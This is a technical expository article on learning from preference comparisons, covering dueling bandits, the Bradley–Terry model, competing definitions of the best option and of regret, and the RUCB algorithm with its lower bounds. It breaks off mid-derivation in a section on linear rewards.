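# Regret guarantees for learning from preference comparisons: dueling bandits, preferential Bayesian optimization and online RLHF

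## Learning from comparisons instead of scores

In preference-based online learning, an algorithm learns which options are good only from answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?", rather than from scores. Researchers have studied this problem since 2009 under the name dueling bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and the same theory now covers part of the training of language models. The main results are regret guarantees, which are theorems that limit the total amount an algorithm can lose while it is learning.

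In each of T rounds, the algorithm, usually called the learner, picks two options and asks a judge which is better. Each such query is called a duel. The learner can use all the answers so far to pick the next pair. In many versions, each round starts with a context, such as a search query or a question to a chatbot, and the options are possible responses to it. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) adds two conditions that much of the theory keeps. For each pair, the probability that the judge prefers one option to the other is fixed, and each answer is independent of the earlier ones. A judge who gets tired or whose taste shifts during the session does not meet these conditions.

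### Why ask for comparisons

Scores often have no natural scale. Yue, Broder and colleagues motivate *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* with an intranet search engine that ships with K ranking functions and has to find the one that works best on a customer's documents. Users don't grade pages of results, but the engine can interleave the results of two ranking functions on one page, and the clicks then indicate which function the user prefers.

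Similarly, someone who adjusts a recipe or a machine's settings by feel can usually tell whether the last change helped, but would struggle to put a number on the result. The argument in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) is based on a finding from prospect theory that people judge differences better than absolute magnitudes.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a scoring formula by hand. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When RLHF is applied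 to language models, the judge compares two answers to the same prompt.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) examines whether comparisons are better evidence than scores or only easier to collect. It reports seven experiments on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph, and others only said which of two items had the larger number. Shah and colleagues converted the numerical answers into orderings and counted the errors. People who compared distances got 17% of the orderings wrong and took 84 seconds, while people who estimated distances got 46% wrong and took 305 seconds. Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks.

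This result should be interpreted with care, because turning scores into orderings discards how far apart the scores were, which comparisons don't capture. One comparison carries a single bit, while a rating from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude only that comparisons are better when their noise is low enough. The advantage of comparisons was also small for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to a question of taste. People disagreed with each other 29% of the time when comparing taglines and 31% when scoring them.

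### Rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of the theory assumes that a hidden number stands behind each option and drives the judge's choices. This number is the reward, r(a) for option a; some papers say "utility". A link function turns the gap between two rewards into a probability of winning. The most common choice is the logistic function σ, and the resulting model of choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

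$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If options A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, C beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and B beats A with the same probability. C beats A with probability σ(2), about 0.88. An option compared with itself wins half the time.

If we add 10 to every reward, A, B and C have rewards 10, 11 and 12. The gaps are the same, so every win probability is the same, and no number of duels could distinguish the two cases. Duels can therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant. Researchers fix this constant by convention. Shah and colleagues, for instance, make the values sum to zero. This doesn't change the gaps or which option is best.

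Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4, however, raises the win probabilities to 0.88 for neighbours and 0.98 for C against A. The unit of reward therefore depends on how consistent the judge is. By definition, a gap of one unit means that the judge prefers the higher-reward option 73% of the time.

The model also requires odds to multiply across pairs, which may not hold for real comparisons. In the example, the odds that C beats B and the odds that B beats A are both e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the odds that C beats A must be their product, about 7.4 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents a 1955 derivation by I. J. Good of the converse, that if each option has one strength and odds multiply in this way for every trio, then the Bradley–Terry model follows. For a hundred options, the model replaces 4,950 separate win probabilities,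 one for each pair, with 99 free parameters.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first proposed the model in the late 1920s, to rate chess players from incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to sensory testing, where people judge taste or smell without a measuring scale and tire if they face many samples at once. He and Terry wrote the model with positive "worths" π, so that a beats b with probability π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)); the reward is the logarithm of the worth. Louis Thurstone's older alternative, published in 1927, uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021), like many works on tuning problems, uses the normal link. Hamilton and colleagues note that the choice seldom matters for fitting data,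 because the fitted models are usually very similar.

### Fitting rewards to answers

The learner estimates rewards from duels by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. In practice, it minimizes the log loss summed over all past duels. If a candidate reward function assigned probability p to the answer the judge actually gave, its loss on that duel is −log p. A candidate that gave C an 88% chance against A has a loss of 0.13 when C wins and 2.13 when C loses, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total.

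Suppose C wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. The best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(73/27), or about 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. If C had won all 100, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, because a larger gap would always fit the results slightly better. Partly for this reason, the theorems assume a known limit on the reward range R, the largest possible gap in reward between two options.

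A single best fit does not show how far off it might be. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set of all the reward functions whose total log loss is within some threshold of the lowest. With an illustrative threshold of 2, the hundred duels between B and C leave every gap from about 0.56 to 1.46 in the set. After a thousand duels with the same share of wins, the set runs from about 0.85 to 1.14. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true reward function in every round at once. The required threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so very large classes are still manageable.

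### Regret and optimism

Regret is the total shortfall, over T rounds, of what the learner chose against the best available choice. In a duel the learner chooses two options, so a common definition charges it for the average of the two:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r(x^\star) - \frac{r(a_t) + r(b_t)}{2} \right),$$

where x* is the best option and a_t and b_t are the two options in round t. (With contexts, the best option may change from round to round.) In the example, a duel between A and B costs 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, a duel between B and C costs 0.5, and a duel of C against itself costs nothing. That last duel also teaches nothing. A learner has to pay for information by showing options that may be bad, and this is the sense in which regret differs from a plain count of questions: the search engine's users see the poor rankings while the engine is finding out that they are poor.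 When there is no reward to count in, "best" and "regret" need other definitions, and several compete.

Many of the algorithms manage this trade-off through optimism. The learner acts as if the most favourable reward function in the confidence set were true, so that uncertain options get tried. A few lines show why this limits regret. Fix one of the two options, a. Among all options b and all reward functions r̃ in the confidence set, pick the combination that gives b the largest lead over a. If the true reward function is in the set, then this imagined lead is at least as large as the real lead of x* over a, because the learner could have picked x* together with the true function. Hence

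$$r(x^\star) - r(b) \;\le\; \big[\tilde r(b) - \tilde r(a)\big] - \big[r(b) - r(a)\big].$$

The left side is the regret from choosing b. The right side is how much the optimistic function overstates b's lead over a, and a duel between the two tests that lead directly. So either b has low regret or the duel's result is likely to be informative. In well-behaved cases the error on the right shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T.

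This leaves open how to choose a. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the best option under the current fit and uses optimism only to choose its opponent. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both options in one step.

### What a √T bound guarantees

A typical theorem states that regret after T rounds is at most c√T, up to logarithmic factors, for some constant c. The average regret per round is then at most c/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. The average also goes to zero under any other bound that grows more slowly than T, and such regret is called sublinear. With c = 10, total regret is at most 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. The total keeps growing, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

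The guarantee doesn't rule out a bad duel in any particular round. If total regret is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, the learner could have shown A against A in 500 of them, adding 2 to the regret each time, and those could be the last 500 rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues write that sublinear regret implies that the learner eventually identifies the best option and selects it consistently. This is slightly too strong, because regret can be sublinear even if bad duels never stop, as long as they become rare enough. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also distinguish bounds on expected regret from bounds that hold with high probability. A bound on expected regret alone allows an occasional run to go very badly.

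The constant c in a regret bound of c√T matters too. If the regret in each round is at most 2, total regret over T rounds is at most 2T whatever the learner does. A bound with c = 10,000 improves on that only after 25 million rounds. Constants this large are a concern because in many proofs c includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

Regret measures only shortfalls in the reward that underlies the judges' choices. If judges prefer fluent answers to correct ones, that reward is higher for fluent answers, and a learner with very low regret will produce them. Regret does not include harm to people other than the judge or mistakes that the judge fails to notice.

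### The two shared premises

Most of these theorems assume that a single reward function exists and that the judge's answers follow from it through the stated link function, usually the logistic one. They also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the class of functions the learner searches.

Bradley reports that in his experience with food and consumer tests the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted well. But a small example from his work with Terry shows how fitting one reward function to several people can hide their disagreements. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first diet won one of its ten duels with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 duels out of 20, which looks like near-indifference, although neither judge was indifferent, so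 a reward function fitted to the pooled answers would describe neither of them. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of an error goes to zero as the difference in reward grows.

Realizability holds automatically when the options form a short list and there is no context, because the learner can search over every possible assignment of numbers to options. It becomes a real assumption once the learner has to generalize to options it has never shown. In the common linear class, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the option, and only the weights are unknown. Realizability then means that a single set of weights gives the true reward gap between any two options in every context. The argument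 from optimism uses this in its first step, where the inequality is justified only if the true function is among the candidates the learner could have picked.

The theory developed around three settings. In dueling bandits, the learner picks a pair of options each round from a list or from a set with known features. In preferential Bayesian optimization, the options are usually points in a continuous space, such as the settings of a machine, and the learner uses a probabilistic model of the reward to choose each pair. In online RLHF, the options are whole answers from a language model, and training changes the model while judges are still comparing its answers.

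## What "best" and "regret" mean when only comparisons are seen

Regret can be measured in reward only if every option has a reward. Without rewards, a learner could find out only how often each option beats each other option, even with unlimited duels. "Best" and "regret" must then be defined in terms of those win probabilities. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the option the learner should end up choosing can depend on which one is used.

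### Four kinds of winner

The win probabilities form a preference matrix, whose entry p(a, b) is the probability that option a wins a duel against option b. One of the two must win, so p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1 and p(a, a) = 1/2. Below, "a beats b" means that p(a, b) is above 1/2, so a wins most of their duels but not necessarily all.

The most demanding definition of "best" is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option. Much of the literature assumes that one exists, but it need not. Suppose that three equally large groups of users choose among options called rock, paper and scissors. The first group ranks them rock, scissors, paper; the second scissors, paper, rock; and the third paper, rock, scissors. If each duel goes to a random user, the preference matrix is:

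| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Paper | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Every option loses to some other option, so there is no Condorcet winner, although no single user has circular preferences.

Under three weaker definitions, a winner always exists. A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. In the cycle above, all three options are both Copeland and Borda winners, because each beats one other option and has a Borda score of 1/2. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any option. In the cycle, this mixture picks each option a third of the time.

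*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the von Neumann winner and used game theory to prove that one exists. Suppose two players each choose a mixture of options, and a random draw from one mixture duels a random draw from the other. Let v be the largest margin above 1/2 that a player can guarantee in her probability of winning if she announces her mixture first. The game is symmetric, so her opponent can also guarantee v if he announces first, which limits her margin to −v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of announcement makes no difference, so v = −v, which means v = 0. A mixture that guarantees this margin of 0 is a von Neumann winner.

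If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner, because any mixture that sometimes picks another option loses to the Condorcet winner more than half the time. The Borda winner may be a different option.

### A matrix with two different winners

Take three new options, again called A, B and C, but with no rewards attached:

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
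|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.225 |

A beats both others, so A is the Condorcet winner. B loses to A more often than not, but it beats C with probability 0.95, which raises its Borda score to (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675. A's score is (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60, so B is the Borda winner.

Whether a learner should choose A or B depends on the opponents the chosen option will face. If someone may later challenge it with the alternative that does best against it, A is the safe choice. If opponents are drawn at random from the list, B will win more often.

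The Borda winner depends on the other candidates in the list. Without C, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If the list contains C and three copies of B, each copy scores (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.50)/4, or about 0.59, and A becomes the Borda winner with 0.60. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a large class of candidates may contain many duplicates. Copeland winners also change when copies are added to a list that has no Condorcet winner, while the von Neumann winner only splits its weight among the copies.

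*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites robustness to estimation errors as an advantage of the Borda winner. Suppose A beat C only 51% of the time. If that fell to 49%, there would be a cycle and no Condorcet winner, but no Borda score would change by more than 0.01.

These disagreements also occur in data on search engines. When Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets from 136 ranking functions and simulated users' clicks, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), which used similar ranking data, the Copeland winners overlapped with the von Neumann winners in 99.94% of the sampled matrices, but with the Borda winners in only 51.49%. The von Neumann winners also mixed fewer options than the definition suggests. In more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled, none mixed more than five, and most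 used one or three.

### Transitivity and the Bradley–Terry model

The A/B/C matrix contains no cycle. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so the options have a consistent order. The winners differ because the sizes of the victories don't fit that order. Write Δ(a, b) = p(a, b) − 1/2 for the margin of a over b. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that whenever a beats b and b beats c,

$$\Delta(a,c) \;\ge\; \max\{\Delta(a,b),\, \Delta(b,c)\}.$$

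In words, a should beat c at least as clearly as b does. Here A's margin over C is 0.10 and B's is 0.45, so the condition fails. A common companion condition, the stochastic triangle inequality, limits the margin from above:

$$\Delta(a,c) \;\le\; \Delta(a,b) + \Delta(b,c).$$

The matrix satisfies this one, since 0.10 is less than 0.10 + 0.45.

The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions. If a has a higher reward than b, and b than c, then the reward gap between a and c is larger than either of the other two gaps. The logistic function is increasing, so the margin is larger too, which gives strong transitivity. For the triangle inequality, multiplying the odds across the two pairs and converting back to margins gives

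$$\Delta(a,c) = \frac{\Delta(a,b) + \Delta(b,c)}{1 + 4\,\Delta(a,b)\,\Delta(b,c)},$$

and the denominator is at least 1. With A's margin over B and B's margin over C from the matrix, the formula would have A beat C about 97% of the time instead of 60%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, all four winners coincide. The option with the highest reward beats every other option, which makes it the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner. It is also at least as likely as any rival to beat each opponent, so no rival has a higher average win probability, which makes it the Borda winner too. This last step uses only strong transitivity, so the winners coincide under any increasing link function, and even without rewards if strong transitivity holds and a Condorcet winner exists.

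Preference cycles and disagreements between the Condorcet and Borda winners can occur separately. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one option beats each of three others 60% of the time, while those three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. The first option is the Condorcet winner. It is also the Borda winner, with a score of 0.60 against about 0.47 for each of the others.

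Real violations of strong transitivity can be small. Komiyama and colleagues reproduce a matrix for six retrieval functions of a scientific search engine, taken from *Beat the Mean Bandit*. The first function beats the second 55% of the time and the second beats the fourth 55% of the time, but the first beats the fourth only 54% of the time. This breaks the condition by one percentage point and leaves the first function as both Condorcet and Borda winner. The violation may be noise, since the original estimates for the second function against the fourth didn't add up to 1 and Komiyama and colleagues had to average them. Some theorems relax the condition to require only that γΔ(a, c) be at least the larger of the other two margins, for some constant γ ≥ 1. The A/B/C matrix would need γ = 4.5.

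### Ways to count regret

A definition of regret must specify the unit of loss and how to combine the losses of the two options in a duel. Reward regret measures the loss from choosing option a as the reward gap r(x*) − r(a), where x* is the best option. Preference regret measures it as p(x*, a) − 1/2, the margin by which a stated opponent, usually the Condorcet winner, beats a. Reward regret has no meaning for the A/B/C matrix, because no set of rewards produces those probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model.

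Average regret is the mean of the two options' losses, and weak regret is the smaller of the two. Average regret is zero only if both options are best, while weak regret is zero if either is. The table gives both regrets for single duels in the A/B/C matrix, where the stated opponent is A, and in a Bradley–Terry example where options X, Y and Z have rewards 2, 1 and 0.

| Duel | Average reward regret | Weak reward regret | Average preference regret | Weak preference regret |
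|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | undefined | undefined | 0.05 | 0 |
| B against C | undefined | undefined | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X against Z | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Y against Z | 1.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Names and definitions vary between papers. Many call average regret "strong regret", but Busa-Fekete and colleagues use "strong" for the loss of the worse option. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) mostly score each round as 0 or 1. Strong regret is 0 only if both options are the best one, and weak regret is 0 if at least one is. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines regret as the sum of the two losses instead of their mean, which doubles every constant.

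Regret also depends on the opponent it is measured against. Against A, options B and C each have a regret of 0.10, although B beats C 95% of the time. Dudík and colleagues instead measure regret against whichever fixed opponent would have done best over the whole run. For a learner that keeps playing B against C, that opponent is B, with an average margin of (0 + 0.45)/2 = 0.225. Under strong transitivity, no fixed opponent does better than the Condorcet winner, because every option loses to the Condorcet winner by the most. Measuring against the best fixed opponent also makes sense when there is no Condorcet winner. In the rock-paper-scissors matrix, a learner that always plays rock keeps losing to paper, while one that plays the three options equally often, in random order, has no expected regret.

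*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures regret as the shortfall in Borda score, which is harder to keep low than regret against a Condorcet winner. In the A/B/C matrix, no algorithm can make both average regrets go to zero, because the two regrets sum to at least 0.075 for every option. A learner that settles on A incurs Borda regret of 0.075 per option in every round, while one that settles on B incurs preference regret of 0.10 against A.

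Under the Bradley–Terry model, it matters less whether regret is measured in preference or in reward, at least for moderate rewards. The slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4, so preference regret is at most a quarter of reward regret. Reward regret is at most R/(σ(R) − 1/2) times preference regret, which is about 2R for a large reward range R. Changing units therefore doesn't by itself introduce a factor exponential in R. It does change how mistakes are weighted. An option with reward 5 below the best has preference regret 0.493, and one with reward 10 below has 0.49995, although the second loses twice as much reward.

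### Which regret suits which use

Average regret fits cases where the user experiences both options. Chen and Frazier give the example of interleaved search results, where the page would be better if all the results came from the better ranking function.

Weak regret fits cases where the user keeps only one option. For example, a food-delivery service that recommends two restaurants succeeds if the customer's favourite is among them. However, weak regret assumes that the customer takes the better option, and under the Bradley–Terry model she sometimes doesn't. In the duel between X and Z, weak regret is zero, but the judge picks Z 12% of the time and loses 2 units when she does, an expected loss of about 0.24. This may not be a real loss if the customer's wishes vary from day to day, since Z may be right for that day. But if she misjudged the options, weak regret understates her loss.

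Weak regret is also much easier to keep low, because the learner can keep the best option in every duel and test challengers against it without adding weak regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, scores each option by its wins minus its losses. The current leader duels one challenger until one of them reaches a score one point above the leader's old score. That option then duels the next challenger, and after a full pass through the list the process starts again. The leader's margin grows with each pass. After ten passes over three options, a challenger needs 31 more wins than losses to take the lead. If the leader wins at least 60% of its duels, the chance that a challenger manages this is below one in 100,000.

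These chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the expected number of rounds without the best option stays below a constant however long the learner runs. For the A/B/C matrix, the constant is 750 rounds under the theorem that assumes only a Condorcet winner. A second theorem, which also assumes a consistent order, has a bound that grows more slowly with the number of options but is about 42,600 rounds here. Both bounds can be loose. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option won 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best one after about 500 duels, while the second theorem's bound is about 5,500 rounds without it.

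No algorithm can match this for average regret. Chen and Frazier cite earlier work showing that, with K options, average regret must grow at least in proportion to K log T in the worst case. Every further check adds regret, because the only duel that adds none is the best option against itself, which gives no information. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on average regret covers both, which is why Ben Yahmed and colleagues state only that one.

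### From regret to a returned option

In some applications, losses during learning don't matter, only the option the learner returns at the end. The relevant measure is then sample complexity, the number of duels needed to return an option within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. It counts every duel equally, however bad its options.

A bound on average regret implies a bound on sample complexity. Suppose expected regret over T rounds is at most c√T. The learner played 2T options in total, two per round. If it returns one of these at random, the expected shortfall of the returned option is exactly the expected average regret per round, so at most c/√T. This is at most ε once

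$$T \ge \frac{c^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes 10,000 duels. Returning the last round's option is unsafe because the bad duels may come last.

This controls only the expected shortfall. By Markov's inequality, a shortfall above ε has probability at most δ if the expected shortfall is at most εδ, which takes c²/(ε²δ²) duels, or a million for ε = δ = 0.1. Several shorter runs need fewer duels. A run of 40,000 duels has an expected shortfall of at most 0.05, so it returns an option within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 1/2. At least one of four independent runs does so with probability at least 15/16. The four runs take 160,000 duels, plus some more to choose among their results.

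With contexts, the learner returns a policy, a rule that assigns an option to each context. It can pick a round at random and return the policy it used to choose one of the two options in that round. The same bound holds if future contexts come from the same distribution as past ones and a policy counts as bad when it does badly on average over them. With preference regret against the best fixed opponent, the learner should return the whole mixture of what it played. If average regret per round is at most ε/2, this mixture wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its duels against any option, so it is an approximate von Neumann winner as Dudík and colleagues define it. By contrast, any single option in the rock-paper-scissors matrix loses two thirds of its duels against some opponent.

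Sometimes the learner can identify the best option exactly. In the A/B/C matrix, B and C each have a preference gap of 0.10 to A. If average preference regret is below 0.05 per round, A makes up more than half of all plays and is therefore the most-played option. Low weak regret does not guarantee this. A learner that always plays A against C has zero weak regret but plays both equally often, so it must use the duel results to choose which to return.

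The conversion also works in reverse. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms that first identify the best option with error probability 1/T, then play it against itself for the remaining rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to preference regret, so the search adds at most its number of duels, and the risk of a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the expected total.

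## How dueling-bandit algorithms achieve low regret

A learner that compared all pairs of options equally often would find the best one, but its regret would grow in proportion to T because it would never stop comparing the bad ones. To keep regret low, it has to stop comparing an option once the answers make that option unlikely to be the best. Researchers first worked out how to do this for a fixed list of K options, then extended the method to options with known features, where an answer about one pair also gives information about other pairs.

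### The original problem

Yue, Joachims and their co-authors set out the dueling-bandit problem in papers from 2009 to 2012. The learner has K options, each pair has a fixed win probability, and regret is the average preference regret against the best option. They assumed that the options have a total order, in which each option beats all those below it, and that the preference matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. A Bradley–Terry model with distinct rewards meets all three conditions.

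Their first algorithm, Interleaved Filter, duels one reference option against all the others. It discards options that clearly lose to the reference and replaces the reference with any option that clearly beats it. According to *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014), the algorithm's expected regret is at most a constant times K log T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest margin by which the best option beats another.

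The later algorithm Beat the Mean needs only the relaxed form of transitivity with a constant γ, but its bound contains the factor γ⁷. For the A/B/C matrix, where γ is 4.5, this factor is about 37,000. In a 2013 version of their paper, Zoghi and colleagues report γ values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions. The user has to supply γ in advance, and if the value is too low, Beat the Mean can settle on the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner. Both algorithms also require T in advance.

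The total order is the least realistic of these assumptions. In the 64 ranking functions that Zoghi and colleagues used, a random subset of any size had a Condorcet winner with probability above 97%, but the probability of a total order fell rapidly with subset size because larger subsets are more likely to contain a cycle. The 97% figure comes from a single data set, and Dudík and colleagues found that Condorcet winners became rare in larger subsets of their own data set.

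### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it can run without knowing T. In round t, it first computes an optimistic estimate of every win probability. If option a has won w of its n duels with option b, this estimate is

$$u(a,b) = \frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n}}.$$

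The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the pair duels more often and grows slowly with t. The parameter α, which must be above 1/2, controls how much the algorithm explores.

RUCB then picks a champion from the options that could still be the Condorcet winner, which are those whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every rival. It then picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion. The champion is also a candidate for challenger, with a value of exactly 1/2, so it duels itself only if no rival has a plausible chance of beating it.

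Suppose RUCB runs on the A/B/C matrix with α = 0.51. After 700 duels, A has won 180 of 300 against B and 228 of 380 against C, and B has won 19 of 20 against C. C's optimistic estimates are 0.49 against A and 0.46 against B, so C is out of the pool. B remains in the pool with A because B's estimate against A is 0.51. The next duel is A against B whichever of them is champion, because B is A's strongest challenger, at 0.51, and A is B's, at 0.71.

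After about 40 more duels with the same share of wins, B's estimate against A also falls below 1/2. A is then the only possible champion and its own strongest challenger, so RUCB plays A against itself, which adds no regret. But the bonus grows with ln t, so B's estimate eventually rises above 1/2 again and RUCB duels A against B again. If B keeps winning 40% of these duels, A and B will have dueled about 470 times after 10,000 rounds and about 705 times after a million.

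### Why RUCB's regret is logarithmic

The proof bounds how often RUCB can play each bad pair. The optimistic estimates give an interval for each win probability p(a, b), from 1 − u(b, a) to u(a, b). With high probability, all these intervals contain the true values from some round onwards.

Suppose that RUCB then picks a champion a that is not the Condorcet winner A, and a challenger b. Since a is in the pool, u(a, b) is at least 1/2. Since RUCB chose b as challenger when it could have chosen A, u(b, a) is at least u(A, a), which is at least p(A, a). The interval for p(a, b) therefore stretches from p(a, A) or lower up to 1/2 or higher, so its width is at least Δ_a, the margin by which A beats a. But the width is 2√(α ln t/n), where n is the number of duels between a and b, which means that

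$$n \le \frac{4\alpha \ln t}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

If A is the champion, the same limit holds with the challenger's margin in place of Δ_a.

There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this argument alone gives regret of order K² log T, which is the bound in the 2013 version. In the 2014 version, when the pool shrinks to a single option, RUCB stores that option and makes it champion half the time for as long as it stays in the pool. Once the stored option is A, at least half of the rounds with any regret are expected to be duels between A and one of its K−1 rivals. The limit on those duels therefore also limits the other rounds with regret, so the total regret is of order K log T.

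For the A/B/C matrix with α = 1, the theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that regret is at most about 2,000 + 200 ln T. After a million rounds, this bound is about 4,700, compared with a worst possible regret of 100,000.

In their experiments, however, Zoghi and colleagues set α to 0.51. At that value, the bound for the same matrix includes a starting period of more than 10^198 rounds, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for the version they tested. In simulations with up to 64 ranking functions and 4.5 million rounds, RUCB nevertheless had less than half the average regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, a strong earlier algorithm, while the regret of Beat the Mean grew linearly throughout.

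### The matching lower bound

In the worst case, expected regret must grow at least in proportion to K log T. Komiyama and colleagues work out the best possible constant for each matrix with a Condorcet winner, among algorithms whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every such matrix. This condition excludes an algorithm that always plays an option A against itself, which has zero regret if A is the best option and very high regret otherwise.

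In the A/B/C matrix, if B beat A slightly more than half the time, instead of 40% of the time, B would be the Condorcet winner. A good algorithm must behave very differently in these two cases, and only duels between A and B can distinguish them. The average evidence from one duel, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is

$$d(p) = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big),$$

which is 0.0201 for p = 0.40. Suppose the learner stops testing B when its total evidence is only (1 − ε) ln T. It would then wrongly dismiss B in the altered matrix with a probability of roughly T^−(1−ε) or more. That mistake costs regret proportional to T, so the expected regret in the altered matrix would be of order T^ε, which the condition on the algorithm rules out. The learner therefore needs at least about ln T/0.0201, or 50 ln T, duels between A and B. After a million rounds that is about 690, close to the 705 in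 the RUCB example.

Adding up the cheapest way to rule out each option gives the lower bound:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ne A} \; \min_{j \text{ beats } i} \; \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2\, d(p(i,j))}.$$

If A beats an option by a small margin Δ, then d is about 2Δ², so ruling out the option takes about ln T/(2Δ²) duels with A. Each duel adds Δ/2 to the regret, for a total of about ln T/(4Δ). Halving Δ halves the regret per duel but quadruples the number of duels, so the total regret doubles.

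The formula includes a minimum because dueling an option against the best one is sometimes an inefficient way to rule it out. Ruling out C through duels with A adds about 2.5 ln T to regret. But B beats C 95% of the time, so duels with B rule out C with about 0.2 ln T of regret, even though neither B nor C is the best option. The lower bound on regret for the whole matrix is about 2.7 ln T, or 37 after a million rounds.

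RUCB's guarantee is therefore optimal in its order, K log T, but its constant is far above the lower bound's. Komiyama and colleagues designed an algorithm, RMED2FH, that attains the lower bound's constant by first estimating which rival can rule out each option with the least regret. A simpler version, RMED1, usually tests options against the likely winner. In simulations, RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every data set except one that Komiyama and colleagues had built with cyclic preferences. They also show that knowing the options have a total order does not change the lower bound, so this stronger assumption cannot reduce the leading term of the regret.

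The bound ln T/(4Δ) goes to infinity as the gap Δ goes to zero, but the regret does not, because playing an option with gap Δ in every round adds at most ΔT. The two bounds are equal when Δ = √(ln T/(4T)), where both are √(T ln T)/2. This is why guarantees that hold for every gap grow like √T instead of log T.

### Rewards that are linear in features

When the list of options is long or changes from round to round, the learner can't test each option separately. In the linear class, each option x is a vector of d known features, and its reward is the weighted sum r(x) = ⟨θ*, x⟩, where θ* is the unknown weight vector. After fitting the weights by maximum likelihood, the learner can predict the reward of options it has never shown.

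A duel between x and y tests the weights only in the direction x − y. The learner keeps track of the directions it has tested in the matrix

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} (x_s - y_s)(x_s - y_s)^\top,$$

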